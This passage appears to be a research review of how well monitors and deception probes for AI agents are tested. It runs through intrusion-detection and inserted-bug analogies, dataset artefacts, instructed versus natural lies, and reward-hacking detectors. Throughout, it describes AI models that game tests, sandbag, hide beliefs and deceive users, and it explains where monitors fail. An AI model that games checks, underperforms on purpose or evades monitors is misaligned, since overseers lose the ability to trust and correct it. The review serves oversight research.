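Computer security researchers faced a similar problem. In 1998 and 1999 the US defence research agency DARPA paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to compare intrusion detection systems, which watch computers and networks for attacks. Real network traffic contains private messages, so the laboratory generated its own traffic. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes a test bed that imitated a small government site, with three weeks of training data, two weeks of test data and more than 200 attacks of 58 types.

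The laboratory said its background traffic resembled that of Air Force bases. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh objected that the laboratory had published no evidence that detectors would produce false alarms at the same rate on this traffic as on real traffic. Real traffic is full of innocent data that is malformed or looks odd, which network researchers call "crud", and some of it resembles an attack. McHugh found no indication that the laboratory had included any crud.

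The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. Probes, in which an attacker looks for weak points, were by far the most common attack in practice, but the 1998 data had only 64 of them, compared with 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine. McHugh acknowledged that none of this might matter, but argued that experimenters who use an artificial environment have to show that it did not affect the result, for instance with a pilot study.

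In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) built a detector so simple that it "could not possibly work". It looked at a single byte in the first packet of each incoming connection. During an attack-free training week, it recorded which of the byte's 256 possible values occurred. During the test, it raised an alarm whenever it saw a new value, unless it had seen another new value in the last minute.

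The best version, which used one byte of the sender's address, detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the 1999 evaluation had detected 40% to 55% of the attacks within their scope, with up to 100 false alarms allowed.

The detector worked because the simulated traffic was unusually regular. Its attack-free weeks contained only 29 outside addresses, so an attack from a new one stood out. Mahoney and Chan counted 24,924 outside addresses in real traffic to a university server, where new visitors arrive all the time. When they mixed this traffic into the training and test data, the detector caught none of the 177 attacks. They also found that many attack packets had a counter value one lower than background packets did, apparently because the laboratory had generated attacks and background on different machines.

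Serious detectors had benefited from such artefacts too. Mahoney and Chan retested four that they had built themselves, allowing each 100 false alarms. The numbers in brackets are detections that they considered legitimate, meaning that the detector had reacted to something that really was part of the attack:

| Detector | Simulated traffic | With real traffic mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| PHAD | 51 (31) | 23 (19) |
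| ALAD | 47 (16) | 12 (10) |
| LERAD | 87 (49) | 30 (25) |
| NETAD | 128 (61) | 41 (27) |

Detections fell by 55% to 74%. Legitimate detections also fell, but less steeply, so the clean background had probably made real signs of an attack easier to see too. Mahoney and Chan acknowledge that the criteria for a legitimate detection were somewhat subjective.

Mixing in real traffic only partly solved the problem. The real traffic came from one server that received hardly any file transfers, so it could not hide artefacts in that kind of traffic, and the attacks were still simulated. Other researchers kept using the original data, which Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) describe in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* as widely used even though its artefacts were well known.

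These detectors learned what was normal from the simulation. A probe or small classifier trained on self-generated transcripts could pick up equally meaningless regularities. A language model with fixed instructions cannot learn them, so it should mainly be misled by artefacts that already look suspicious or reassuring, such as talk of a side task.

### Bugs inserted on purpose

Like real attacks, known bugs in real software are scarce, so researchers often test bug-finding tools on bugs they have inserted into working programs. Unlike most developers of monitors, these researchers have had enough real examples to compare the inserted bugs directly with real ones.

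He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, trained a classifier to recognise code that uses the wrong variable. It was almost perfect on inserted bugs. When they replaced these with real bugs from public code, precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%. When they also added correct code until bugs were as rare as in practice, precision was 3%. They had trained the classifier on inserted bugs, so the drop combines two problems. Real bugs may be harder to find in general, and this classifier had learned to find inserted ones. A developer who trains and tests a monitor on attacks from the same generator would face both problems.

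In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) tested eight fuzzers, which are tools that try to crash a program by feeding it huge numbers of altered inputs. Over a total of more than 80 years of processor time, the fuzzers found most of the inserted bugs in many of the programs, but none of at least 50 known real bugs in the same software.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the real bugs would have gone unnoticed without a memory-checking tool that the experiments did not use, and 17 of them could occur only with settings the fuzzers never tried. In a later experiment, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four known bugs in one program.

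But Bundt and colleagues also found a difference between inserted and real bugs that doesn't depend on the settings. The main insertion tool, LAVA, places bugs along a path that the program already takes on some ordinary input. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 inserted bugs were at most one step away from code that fuzzers reached easily. By contrast, two real bugs that they examined by hand lay behind at least two functions outside that code.

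The way LAVA triggers its bugs was another sign that they were made for a test. Many of them cause a crash when part of the input equals a specific number written in the program. In day-long runs, a popular fuzzer called AFL found 15 of 861 inserted bugs. When Bundt and colleagues gave it a list of the constants in each program, it found 655. A developer who saw only the second figure would overestimate how well AFL finds bugs that LAVA didn't insert.

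Inserted bugs are not always easier to detect, however. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023) reports that models tuned on real bugs did worse at detecting inserted bugs than models tuned on inserted ones. It also presents a way of inserting bugs that are harder to detect than those from other tools. A detector does worse when the bugs it meets differ from the bugs it learned from, whether it learned from real bugs or inserted ones.

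### Checking a test set for artefacts

The easiest check is to see whether a deliberately crude classifier can tell harmful test transcripts from harmless ones using only their length, word counts or format features. The developer trains it on some of the transcripts and tests it on the rest, keeping transcripts from the same task in the same group. If its AUROC is well above 0.5, a monitor could do well on the test without analyzing what the agent did.

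This idea became popular in language research. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined datasets in which people had read a sentence and written another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. A simple classifier could often identify the relationship from the written sentence alone, because the writers had habits such as adding a purpose when they wanted a sentence that did neither.

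*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also found such artefacts in sentences written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked much better on other models' sentences than on human ones, which suggests that the models write in similar ways. Adding attacks from a second model may therefore reduce artefacts less than a developer would hope.

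A good score by the crude classifier does not prove that the monitor uses the same shortcut. Some surface differences are also part of the behaviour, since an agent doing two jobs usually writes more than an agent doing one.

A bad score proves even less, because the check can only rule out the shortcuts that someone thought to test. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, put one code word in each of two sentences, so that the pair gave away the answer but neither word did by itself. A classifier that reads only one sentence can do no better than chance on such data, while one that reads both can be perfect. On a real dataset, a classifier that saw only the second sentence was 70.1% accurate. Adding the last noun of the first sentence, which looks useless to a human reader, raised this to 74.6%.

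A developer can also train a classifier to distinguish harmless transcripts made by the test generator from harmless real ones, splitting the data so that no user or project appears in both the training and test sets. Using only harmless transcripts is better because a classifier trained on test attacks and ordinary deployment transcripts may simply learn to recognise harm. The developer can then run the classifier on the test attacks and compare the monitor's recall on those that look most and least artificial. If recall is about the same, the differences the classifier found probably don't matter much.

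This check can raise false alarms when the real sample is narrow. Kissane and colleagues asked a judge to pick out one audit from many real conversations, and it sometimes mentioned that the audit was longer. Most real conversations in their sample were short, but many real conversations are long. The check can also miss artefacts that occur only in attacks, because the classifier was trained on harmless transcripts.

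The developer can test whether the monitor reacts to artefacts by putting harmless transcripts through the same process as the attacks. The developer gives the agent a harmless side task, such as tidying a file, then deletes the instruction from the transcript and makes any other edits that the attacks received. If the monitor flags 5% of ordinary harmless transcripts but 30% of these, much of its apparent skill at catching attacks may come from reacting to artefacts of the process.

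*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports a similar experiment that tested deception probes on text that was false but not deceptive, such as sarcasm, answers in the character of a medieval peasant, and translations of a deceptive line. The probes often had high false positive rates, which suggests that they were detecting how deceptive text looks rather than intent to deceive.

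However, a harmless side task won't lead an agent to write "exfiltrate", so this check misses wording that comes from the description of the harm. It can also penalize the monitor unfairly, because an agent that does unrequested work, even harmless work, is behaving strangely, and a monitor might be right to flag it.

The most direct check is to remove a suspected artefact and measure recall again on the same attacks. Here is an invented result for 200 attacks, before and after someone rewrote every mention of a side task:

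| | Flagged after | Not flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before | 150 | 24 |
| Not flagged before | 6 | 20 |

Recall falls 9 points, from 87% to 78%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Without the wording, the monitor missed 24 attacks it had caught before but caught 6 it had missed, so the artefact may have helped it on some attacks and hindered it on others. The developer should also rewrite some unrelated sentences in a separate copy of the attacks. If recall changes as much there, the change comes from the rewriting rather than the artefact.

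Rewording alone can make a detector fail. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) examined models that researchers had trained to give wrong answers. Simple classifiers could detect this from the internal activity of most of the models, even on a different set of questions, but not on paraphrases of the original questions. A developer who had tested only on new questions would have thought the detector fairly robust.

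Removing artefacts can also remove evidence that the monitor would have in deployment. If a real saboteur would write "exfiltrate" in its reasoning, deleting the word makes the measured recall too low. Perhaps more often, the removal is incomplete. Bundt and colleagues tried to make LAVA's bugs harder to trigger by requiring three parts of the input to satisfy an equation, instead of requiring one part to match a number. Several fuzzers set two of the three parts to 0 or 1, which reduced the equation to the simple match it was meant to replace.

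## Whether a model told to misbehave is a fair example of misbehaviour

Even after removing every artefact from a set of test attacks, a developer who measures recall on them still assumes that each one is an example of what the monitor should catch. This assumption is weakest for deception. Whether a false statement is deceptive depends on what the model believes and is trying to do, and a model that says something false because it was told to may not be trying to deceive anybody.

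Wrong labels can push measured recall in either direction. If a share e of the supposed attacks are not really misbehaviour, and the monitor flags a share f of those, then

measured recall = (1 − e) × true recall + e × f

Suppose a quarter of the examples labelled as misbehaviour are mislabelled, and measured recall is 70%. If the monitor flags only 10% of the mislabelled examples, its recall on real misbehaviour is 90%. If it flags all of them, perhaps because a model playing a villain is easy to spot, its recall on real misbehaviour is 60%. The developer usually doesn't know what fraction of the examples are mislabelled or what fraction of those the monitor flags.

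### Doubts about deception labels

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they need to tell whether a deception detector works. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. They argue that many examples in existing test sets could be something simpler.

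The behaviour may be a conditioned reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues compare the dog to a model that researchers fine-tuned (trained further on chosen examples) to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Researchers can tell the difference by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it. A dog that keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner is probably acting out of habit. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) similarly advises evaluators to vary a model's incentives and how closely it is supervised.

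The model may also be playing a role. In MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, after an incident that nobody else knows about. The President asks if the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, which is scored as dishonest in MASK. But it wrote the answer as fiction, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, its answer was very often an AI safety researcher. An actor who speaks false lines on stage isn't lying to the audience, and Gemini may likewise have had no intention to deceive that a detector could find.

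Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and then found it very hard to make Gemini take back its claim to be Qwen. Telling Gemini to stop roleplaying almost always ended a MASK role, and it also worked if the original prompt had said "Pretend you are Qwen". It did not work if the prompt had simply said that the model was Qwen. They conclude that this statement had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so that its false answer was sincere rather than a lie.

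### Probes trained on instructed lies

These doubts are especially serious for probes, because many deception probes learn from instructed lies. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. The simplest kind of probe gives every number a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

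score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of numbers, w the list of weights, b a constant, and e the base of natural logarithms. To train the probe, a researcher runs honest and deceptive responses through the model, records h for each, and adjusts w and b until the deceptive responses score close to 1 and the honest ones close to 0. Training doesn't change the language model. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model computes h anyway.

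Much of the later work builds on a probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They paired factual statements with prompts that called for either honesty or deception, and trained the probe on the model's activity at one layer. They then tested it in scenarios where the model lied without being told to, such as when a trading bot hides its insider trading from its boss. They reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate.

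Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found that the code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, whereas the probe's verdict depends on the average score over a whole response. After they corrected this, recall fell to 73.2%. Smith and colleagues also question the insider trading scenario, because the prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a bot called Alpha, and the lie may be part of the role.

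Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, compared instructed and uninstructed lies. They put a sensitive fact in the prompts of two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and collected truthful and deceptive answers. A lie-detection probe had an AUROC of 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger, but more than 90% of the lies were instructed. The probe scored instructed lies higher than truthful answers to the same questions at least 90% of the time. It did so for uninstructed lies only 53% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At the threshold in use, the probe flagged 9% of the smaller model's uninstructed lies and 2% of the larger model's.

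Some of the labels behind this high miss rate are doubtful. In one scenario, an audit had found that explosives passed through a shipping company's checks. The supposedly deceptive answer disclosed this in nearly the same words as the truthful one, and the probe gave the two almost identical scores. Other uninstructed lies misled by omission or euphemism. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore don't consider the result strong evidence that the probe is broken. We can't tell from these figures whether the probe misses most subtle lies or many of these answers aren't lies.

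Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, got more encouraging results with another 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Here are the AUROCs of the best probes:

| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on uninstructed lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Uninstructed lies | 0.999 | 0.981 |

Both probes did better on instructed lies, even the one that had never trained on them. Instructed lies therefore seem to be an easier test whatever the training data, and a developer who tests only on them will probably overestimate recall. Transfer was much worse when the probe also had to identify the type of lie. The probe trained on instructed lies correctly classified only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions. These results come from one model and from scenarios that another language model wrote, so the exact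 numbers may not hold elsewhere.

The wording of the instruction matters too. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompts used to produce the training lies explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of training data or layer. Picking the best single probe for all types of deception raised the AUROC by 0.032, compared with 0.108 for picking the best probe for each type in hindsight.

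### Lies that the model did not write

Researchers also train many probes on off-policy text, which the model being probed did not write. They can run somebody else's lie through the model and record its activity, but reading a lie may not produce the same activity as deciding to tell one. Probes can also lose accuracy when the subject matter changes. Kirch and colleagues (2025) tested probes for eight kinds of behaviour, and deception probes lost the most accuracy when the training and test data came from different domains.

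Training a probe on the model's own text seems to help somewhat. In the experiment with the two Llama models, a probe trained on the larger model's own lies ranked that model's uninstructed lies above the truthful answers 72% of the time, compared with 53% for a probe trained on existing text. For the smaller model, the figures were 61% and 54%. Most of the self-written lies used for training were still instructed, so these results don't show how well a probe would do after training on truly on-policy lies.

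Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected models' own lies in 12 settings, including some where the model agreed with a user's mistake or pretended to be unable to do something. They then fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma family to detect whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Here too, the labels may partly explain the gap. A stronger model with full information changed about 25% of them on review. Hopkins and colleagues raise the possibility that some of the lies were reflexes, or sincere statements by a model in a role. If so, the detectors may have learned to recognise the settings.

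On-policy examples can be impossible to get when the model is under suspicion. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). It trained probes on text from a smaller model told to underperform, and the probes failed on one of the sandbagging models. To train on the suspect models' own text, the team would have needed tasks on which those models were definitely doing their best, and it didn't know of any.

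### Possible ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five ways to get better labels or do without them. They think most are worthwhile but none solves the problem by itself.

A detector could look for any statement the model believes to be false, regardless of its intent. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception. But a researcher still has to know what the model believes, decide whether lines in a story count, and check that the prompt hasn't changed the belief. A lie-detection contest that EleutherAI entered identified the model's beliefs by asking it about a topic several times without pressure to lie and treating a consistent answer as its belief. This assumes that the belief stays the same under pressure, which the Qwen experiment gives some reason to doubt.

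Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid much of the difficulty by training mostly on cases where the truth is in the transcript, such as when a model misreports the result of a tool it has just used. They estimate that fewer than 1% of the 163,016 transcripts in their dataset are mislabelled. The drawback is that their target leaves out true but misleading statements, so it would exclude many of the subtle omissions that the two Llama models produced.

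Researchers can label a response as honest or deceptive by reading the model's reasoning. If the model writes down a plan to mislead the user before it answers, the deceptive label is almost certainly correct. But any deception the model doesn't write down is labelled honest. A detector that caught this deception would therefore get a worse false positive rate, while one that only recognised talk of deception would score very well. Smith and colleagues considered such labels sound for the models of 2025, but expect that later models may be able to deceive without writing down a plan.

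Researchers can fine-tune a model to misbehave without any instruction in the prompt. They often call the result a model organism, after the animals biologists breed for experiments. Fine-tuning shapes what a model does, but not necessarily what it believes. A model trained to say the sky is green may believe it or may only say it. Researchers can check by questioning the model, but if they have also trained it to hide the belief, its answers are not much use.

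Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then built 13 of their own, with hidden behaviours such as deliberately doing badly at maths or assuming that the user is a woman. To make each one, they described the behaviour in a prompt, collected the model's responses, had another model edit them lightly, and fine-tuned the original model on the edited responses with the prompt removed. The finished models mention the behaviour in their reasoning but deny it in their answers.

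To test whether the beliefs went deeper, they used tasks where the belief mattered but was not mentioned, such as a French translation in which the grammar depends on the user's gender. The better of the two base models assumed the gender from its training in 78% of such tasks.

Three detectors that had worked on instructed lies did much worse on these models. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of recall and the share of honest answers that the detector does not flag, so guessing gives 0.5. All figures are medians.

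| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, fine-tuned | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its balanced accuracy was close to guessing. This suggests part of the problem was the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set using ordinary chat replies. A language model that read the reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies where the reasoning revealed the belief.

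Fine-tuning was not the only cause of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model the original prompt about the user's gender, the Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions still did badly. These detectors had trouble with this type of lie even when the model was instructed to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in this test, so fine-tuning probably explains its lower score on the fine-tuned versions.

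Larger probes may do better. When *Telling FIBS* tested probes on seven of these model organisms and a new one, AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight, but only 0.63 for the one that deliberately does badly at maths. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when it denies having it, and AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour. But Cooney and colleagues had found that their maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, which they took as evidence of belief. Depending on who is right, the low score is due to either the probe or incorrect labels.

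Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity that more careful work can't entirely remove. To prove that a model organism is lying, researchers have to detect the lie by some method, so lies that no existing method can detect never make it into the test set.

**Collecting natural cases.** An agent that acts in the world gives better evidence of what it believes than a chatbot does, because its actions can contradict its words. Smith and colleagues are therefore optimistic about studying reward hacking. But they warn that natural cases often have more possible explanations than staged ones, and that much reward hacking is probably reflexive. Severe cases are also scarce.

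*Telling FIBS* includes a nearly natural test, which uses false statements that models developed in China make about politically sensitive subjects. AUROC was at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. However, the test used only answers that a judge scored as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, and leaving out borderline cases tends to make a detector look better.

A detector that learns from simple lies might also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept this possibility but object that nobody can check it without some confirmed examples of strategic deception. A company would want such a check before it paused a deployment because of a detector's score. The situation had changed little by October 2026, when *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found that most studies of strategic deception still used explicit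 instructions or strong guidance. It describes the gap between such deception and deception that arises from a model's own objectives as unresolved.

### When intent doesn't matter

Much of this is irrelevant if the monitor is meant to catch harmful actions. If an agent sends confidential files to an outsider, it has leaked them whether it followed an instruction or had its own reasons. A test built on such actions only needs evidence that the agent carried them out. A program can often check this, as Storf and colleagues did with their side tasks. Cooney and colleagues accept this for what they call the weak hope, that detectors will be one useful tool among several, which they contrast with the strong hope of making confident claims about what a model believes. Smith and colleagues also think a purely behavioural approach might be more fruitful, although they wouldn't call the result a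 deception detector.

*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe can be useful without access to the deceiver's intentions. It ran transcripts of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to that model's activations. The probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979, so it must have relied on information that another model could extract from the transcripts. But its recall was modest, at 56.8% with a 2% false positive rate and 18.9% with a 1% rate.

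So an instructed harmful action can be a valid positive, though it may not be typical of what a deployed agent would do.

The defence also depends on what the monitor reads. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tested their probes on agents secretly instructed to carry out a harmful side task in two simulated work environments. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, slightly above the best monitors that read only the agents' actions. The instruction can affect those monitors only through what the agent does and writes, but it can affect a probe more directly, because the probe reads the internal activity of a model that has the instruction in its context.

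In one environment, the researchers added the question "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" before reading the probe's score, because vaguer questions caused too many false alarms. An agent that turned to sabotage on its own would have no side task in its prompt, and the probe might respond differently. The same test set can therefore be a fair test of a monitor that reads actions but too easy for a probe.

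In other cases, the action alone doesn't show whether anything is wrong. Copying a database could be a backup or a theft, depending on what the agent had permission to do. The problem is worse for sandbagging, since a wrong answer to a maths question looks the same whether the model couldn't solve it or chose not to. Two models may also give the same denial of a hidden goal when one is lying and the other is telling the truth. Labels for these cases have to come from outside the transcript, for example from how well the same model does when it has no reason to hold back. The blue team in the sandbagging game had no such results.

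## Monitors tried on exploits that models learned in training

The most direct way to test whether self-generated attacks are a good guide is to build a monitor with them and run it on misbehaviour that a model learned on its own. So far this has been practical mainly for reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever scored well, which can turn a rare hack into a habit within a few hundred updates.

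### OpenAI's training run

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), measured how well two monitors caught hacks during the OpenAI training run described earlier, in which an agent found two hacks that worked almost everywhere. Both monitors were GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent, with instructions to look for signs of cheating on the tests. One read the whole transcript, while the other saw only the agent's tool calls and final output. Their recall was:

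| Monitor reads | Ending the program early | Skipping the tests | Both hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and output only | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Reasoning as well | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The agent often wrote down its plan to cheat, which helps explain why seeing its reasoning helped the monitor so much. The monitor that couldn't see the reasoning caught one hack twice as often as the other, although both were very simple, so its overall recall depended heavily on how common each hack was in the test set.

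Baker and colleagues identified the runs that contained a hack by searching the transcripts for text that the two hacks leave behind. This only works for hacks that someone has already noticed, and these two were unusually easy to notice. They spread to nearly every training environment, so a person reading a handful of runs would probably have come across them. Researchers found one at about the same time as the monitor. The monitor flagged the other first, so that hack may be in the test partly because this monitor could detect it.

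Suppose that 9,000 runs contain one of the two known hacks and another 1,000 contain hacks that nobody has noticed. If the monitor catches 95% of the known hacks and 30% of the others, its true recall is 88.5%, but the rules can only measure its 95% recall on the known hacks. If staff then fix the bugs behind the known hacks, as OpenAI's did, only the unnoticed hacks remain, and recall drops to 30% without any change in the monitor.

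The monitor that read the reasoning also flagged rarer hacks that worked only on particular problems, such as writing placeholder code where the tests were thin. It had no description of these hacks, so it could catch some that nobody had anticipated. But its recall on them can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many it missed. Baker and colleagues report finding few hacks that the monitor had not flagged, but acknowledge that there may be many they are unaware of.

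### A detector prepared before the model hacked

The OpenAI monitor had only general instructions, so this result can't show whether a monitor built from self-generated attacks would work on exploits learned in training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested this directly in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, using two versions of GPT-OSS-20b, the open model from EleutherAI's experiment. The earlier version almost never hacked. The later one hacked often, after 360 steps of reinforcement learning on programming problems with a faulty test runner. On the same prompts, they confirmed five hacks among 1,995 responses from the earlier version, while their rules flagged 970 responses from the later one.

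Three flaws in the test runner let a program make every equality check succeed, end the process before the checks finished, or alter the test report. The model's instructions described all three flaws and prohibited exploiting them.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu first had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, write imitation responses to these problems. Of the 1,035 they accepted, 534 used an exploit, 247 considered one but rejected it, and 254 solved the problem without mentioning exploits. Including rejected exploits was sensible, because otherwise a detector could learn to react to any mention of cheating. They also varied the exploit, when the writer first thought of it, and how long the writer deliberated.

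They then ran these texts through the earlier model and recorded its internal activity at one layer. The earlier model only had to read about hacking, so they could do this before any model had learned to hack.

The detector compresses the activity up to each token t into a list of 128 numbers, z(t). A second small network, T, tries to predict the next list from the current one. Training reduces

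average size of T(z(t)) − z(t+1), plus 0.1 × labelling error

The first term encourages the 128 numbers to capture whatever helps predict the model's later processing. The labelling error depends on only one of the numbers, which should be high where the text adopts or carries out an exploit and low elsewhere. The detector converts that number into a score between 0 and 1 for each token. Ustaomeroglu and Qu call the general approach Representational Effective Theory.

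The detector, frozen after training, was run on 553 responses that the later model had written to other problems. Fixed rules labelled 278 of these as hacked and 275 as honest. The detector raised an alarm if at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7. It flagged all 278 hacked responses and 14 of the honest ones, a false positive rate of 5.1%. If the hacked responses are independent, catching all 278 implies with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most about 1.1% of such responses.

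Some of the alarms counted as false may be correct. A language-model judge found hacking-related passages in 10 of the 14 responses. In one, the model had committed to an exploit but stopped before writing its final answer, which is the only part the rules check. In several others, it had considered an exploit and then dropped it.

The detector also picked out where the hacking occurred, with a token-level AUROC of 0.995. This figure is slightly inflated because the labels leave out passages in which the model merely considers a hack, which are probably the hardest to classify. But the AUROC for whole responses, which uses every token, was 0.997. Two simpler detectors trained on the same material did worse.

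### Changing the text and changing the model

The detector was trained on text written by Claude and on the earlier model's internal activity, but it was tested on the later model's own writing and internal activity. Because the text source and the model both changed, a bad overall result would not have shown which change caused it, and a good one could in principle have masked a problem with one of them.

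Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore compare four detectors in an appendix. They trained two on Claude's text and two on the later model's responses. In each pair, one detector learned from the earlier model's activity as it read the text, and the other learned from the later model's activity. All four caught every hacked response in the test, with similar numbers of false alarms.

Neither change did noticeable damage here, which is more encouraging than most results for deception probes. A plausible reason is that this kind of hack is explicit in the reasoning and code, so detecting it doesn't require working out what the model believes.

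However, all four detectors got perfect scores, so the comparison cannot reveal small differences between them. One of the changes might matter a lot on subtler hacks. The detectors also had training sets of different sizes, and the comparison used one random seed and one fairly small update to the model.

### How much the designers knew

The more serious limits arise because Ustaomeroglu and Qu knew the exploits beforehand. Claude received the same instructions as the model under test, including descriptions of all three exploits, and the labelling rules covered only those three, so the training attacks and test attacks were certain to overlap. If the model had invented a fourth kind of hack, the rules would have counted it as honest. This may have happened in one of the 14 false alarms, where the model proposed to recognize the given test inputs and return the matching answers.

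The shared instructions may also have made the hacks easier to recognize. In the published excerpts, the later model uses phrases from its instructions, such as "exit hack" and "always equal hack". An agent that discovered the same flaw by itself would have no ready-made name for it. Like the "side task" wording in prompted cases, these names could help the detector in this test but be absent in deployment.

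The people who designed the prompt for Claude had already read responses from the later model, so they knew what they were imitating, although they gave Claude none of those responses. They also looked at the later model's outputs before choosing the alarm threshold, which affects the count of 278 out of 278 but not the AUROC. A developer preparing for a model that doesn't exist yet could do neither.

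Claude's hacking examples in the training text were also shorter than the honest ones, with a median of 805 words compared with roughly 1,080, so a detector could have learned to associate short responses with hacking. Length may have helped the detector, but it can't explain the whole result, because the detector found the right passages within responses.

### Attempts and successes

The labels in a training set can also determine which learned exploits a monitor misses. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 runs in which an open model, Qwen3-8B, had up to three tries at a programming problem. In one variant, the model could edit the tests as well as its solution. In the other, the tests were read-only, but the model could still write a program that recognized the example inputs and printed the expected answers.

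Each run has two labels, one for attempt and one for success. A run counts as an attempt if the final files contain a shortcut, such as an altered test or a hard-coded answer. It counts as a success only if it also passes the visible tests and fails a hidden set. For example, an agent that deletes one test but still fails another visible test has made an attempt without succeeding.

Jiang and colleagues trained the same detectors on each kind of label and measured how well they recognized attempts. These are AUROCs for the problems with editable tests:

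| Detector | Trained on attempts | Trained on successes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activity while writing the code | 0.981 | 0.650 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you respond truthfully?" | 0.990 | 0.149 |
| Small language model that reads the files | 0.981 | 0.252 |

A score of 0.149 is far worse than guessing. The detector usually rated an attempted shortcut as less suspicious than honest work, because its training data labelled failed shortcuts as harmless. The gap was much smaller when the tests were read-only, so success labels don't always harm the detector this much.

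Nearly all the successes in training came from the read-only variant, which could have explained the difference. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only runs with editable tests and the same number of positive examples. Two detectors scored 0.94 and 0.99 with attempt labels, but 0.44 and 0.18 with success labels.

Leaving failed attempts out of the training data raised the last two scores only to 0.51 and 0.65. This matters for self-generated attacks because developers often discard the ones that didn't work, as Storf and colleagues did. If a developer trains and tests a monitor only on successful attacks, the test won't reveal that the monitor misses failed ones.

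Jiang and colleagues trained on 375 problems and tested on 315 others. They calculated the AUROC within each problem and averaged the results, because models hack some problems far more than others and a detector could otherwise do well by recognizing those problems. Of the 333 successes in the editable part of the test set, 80% came from three problems.

### From prompted shortcuts to learned ones

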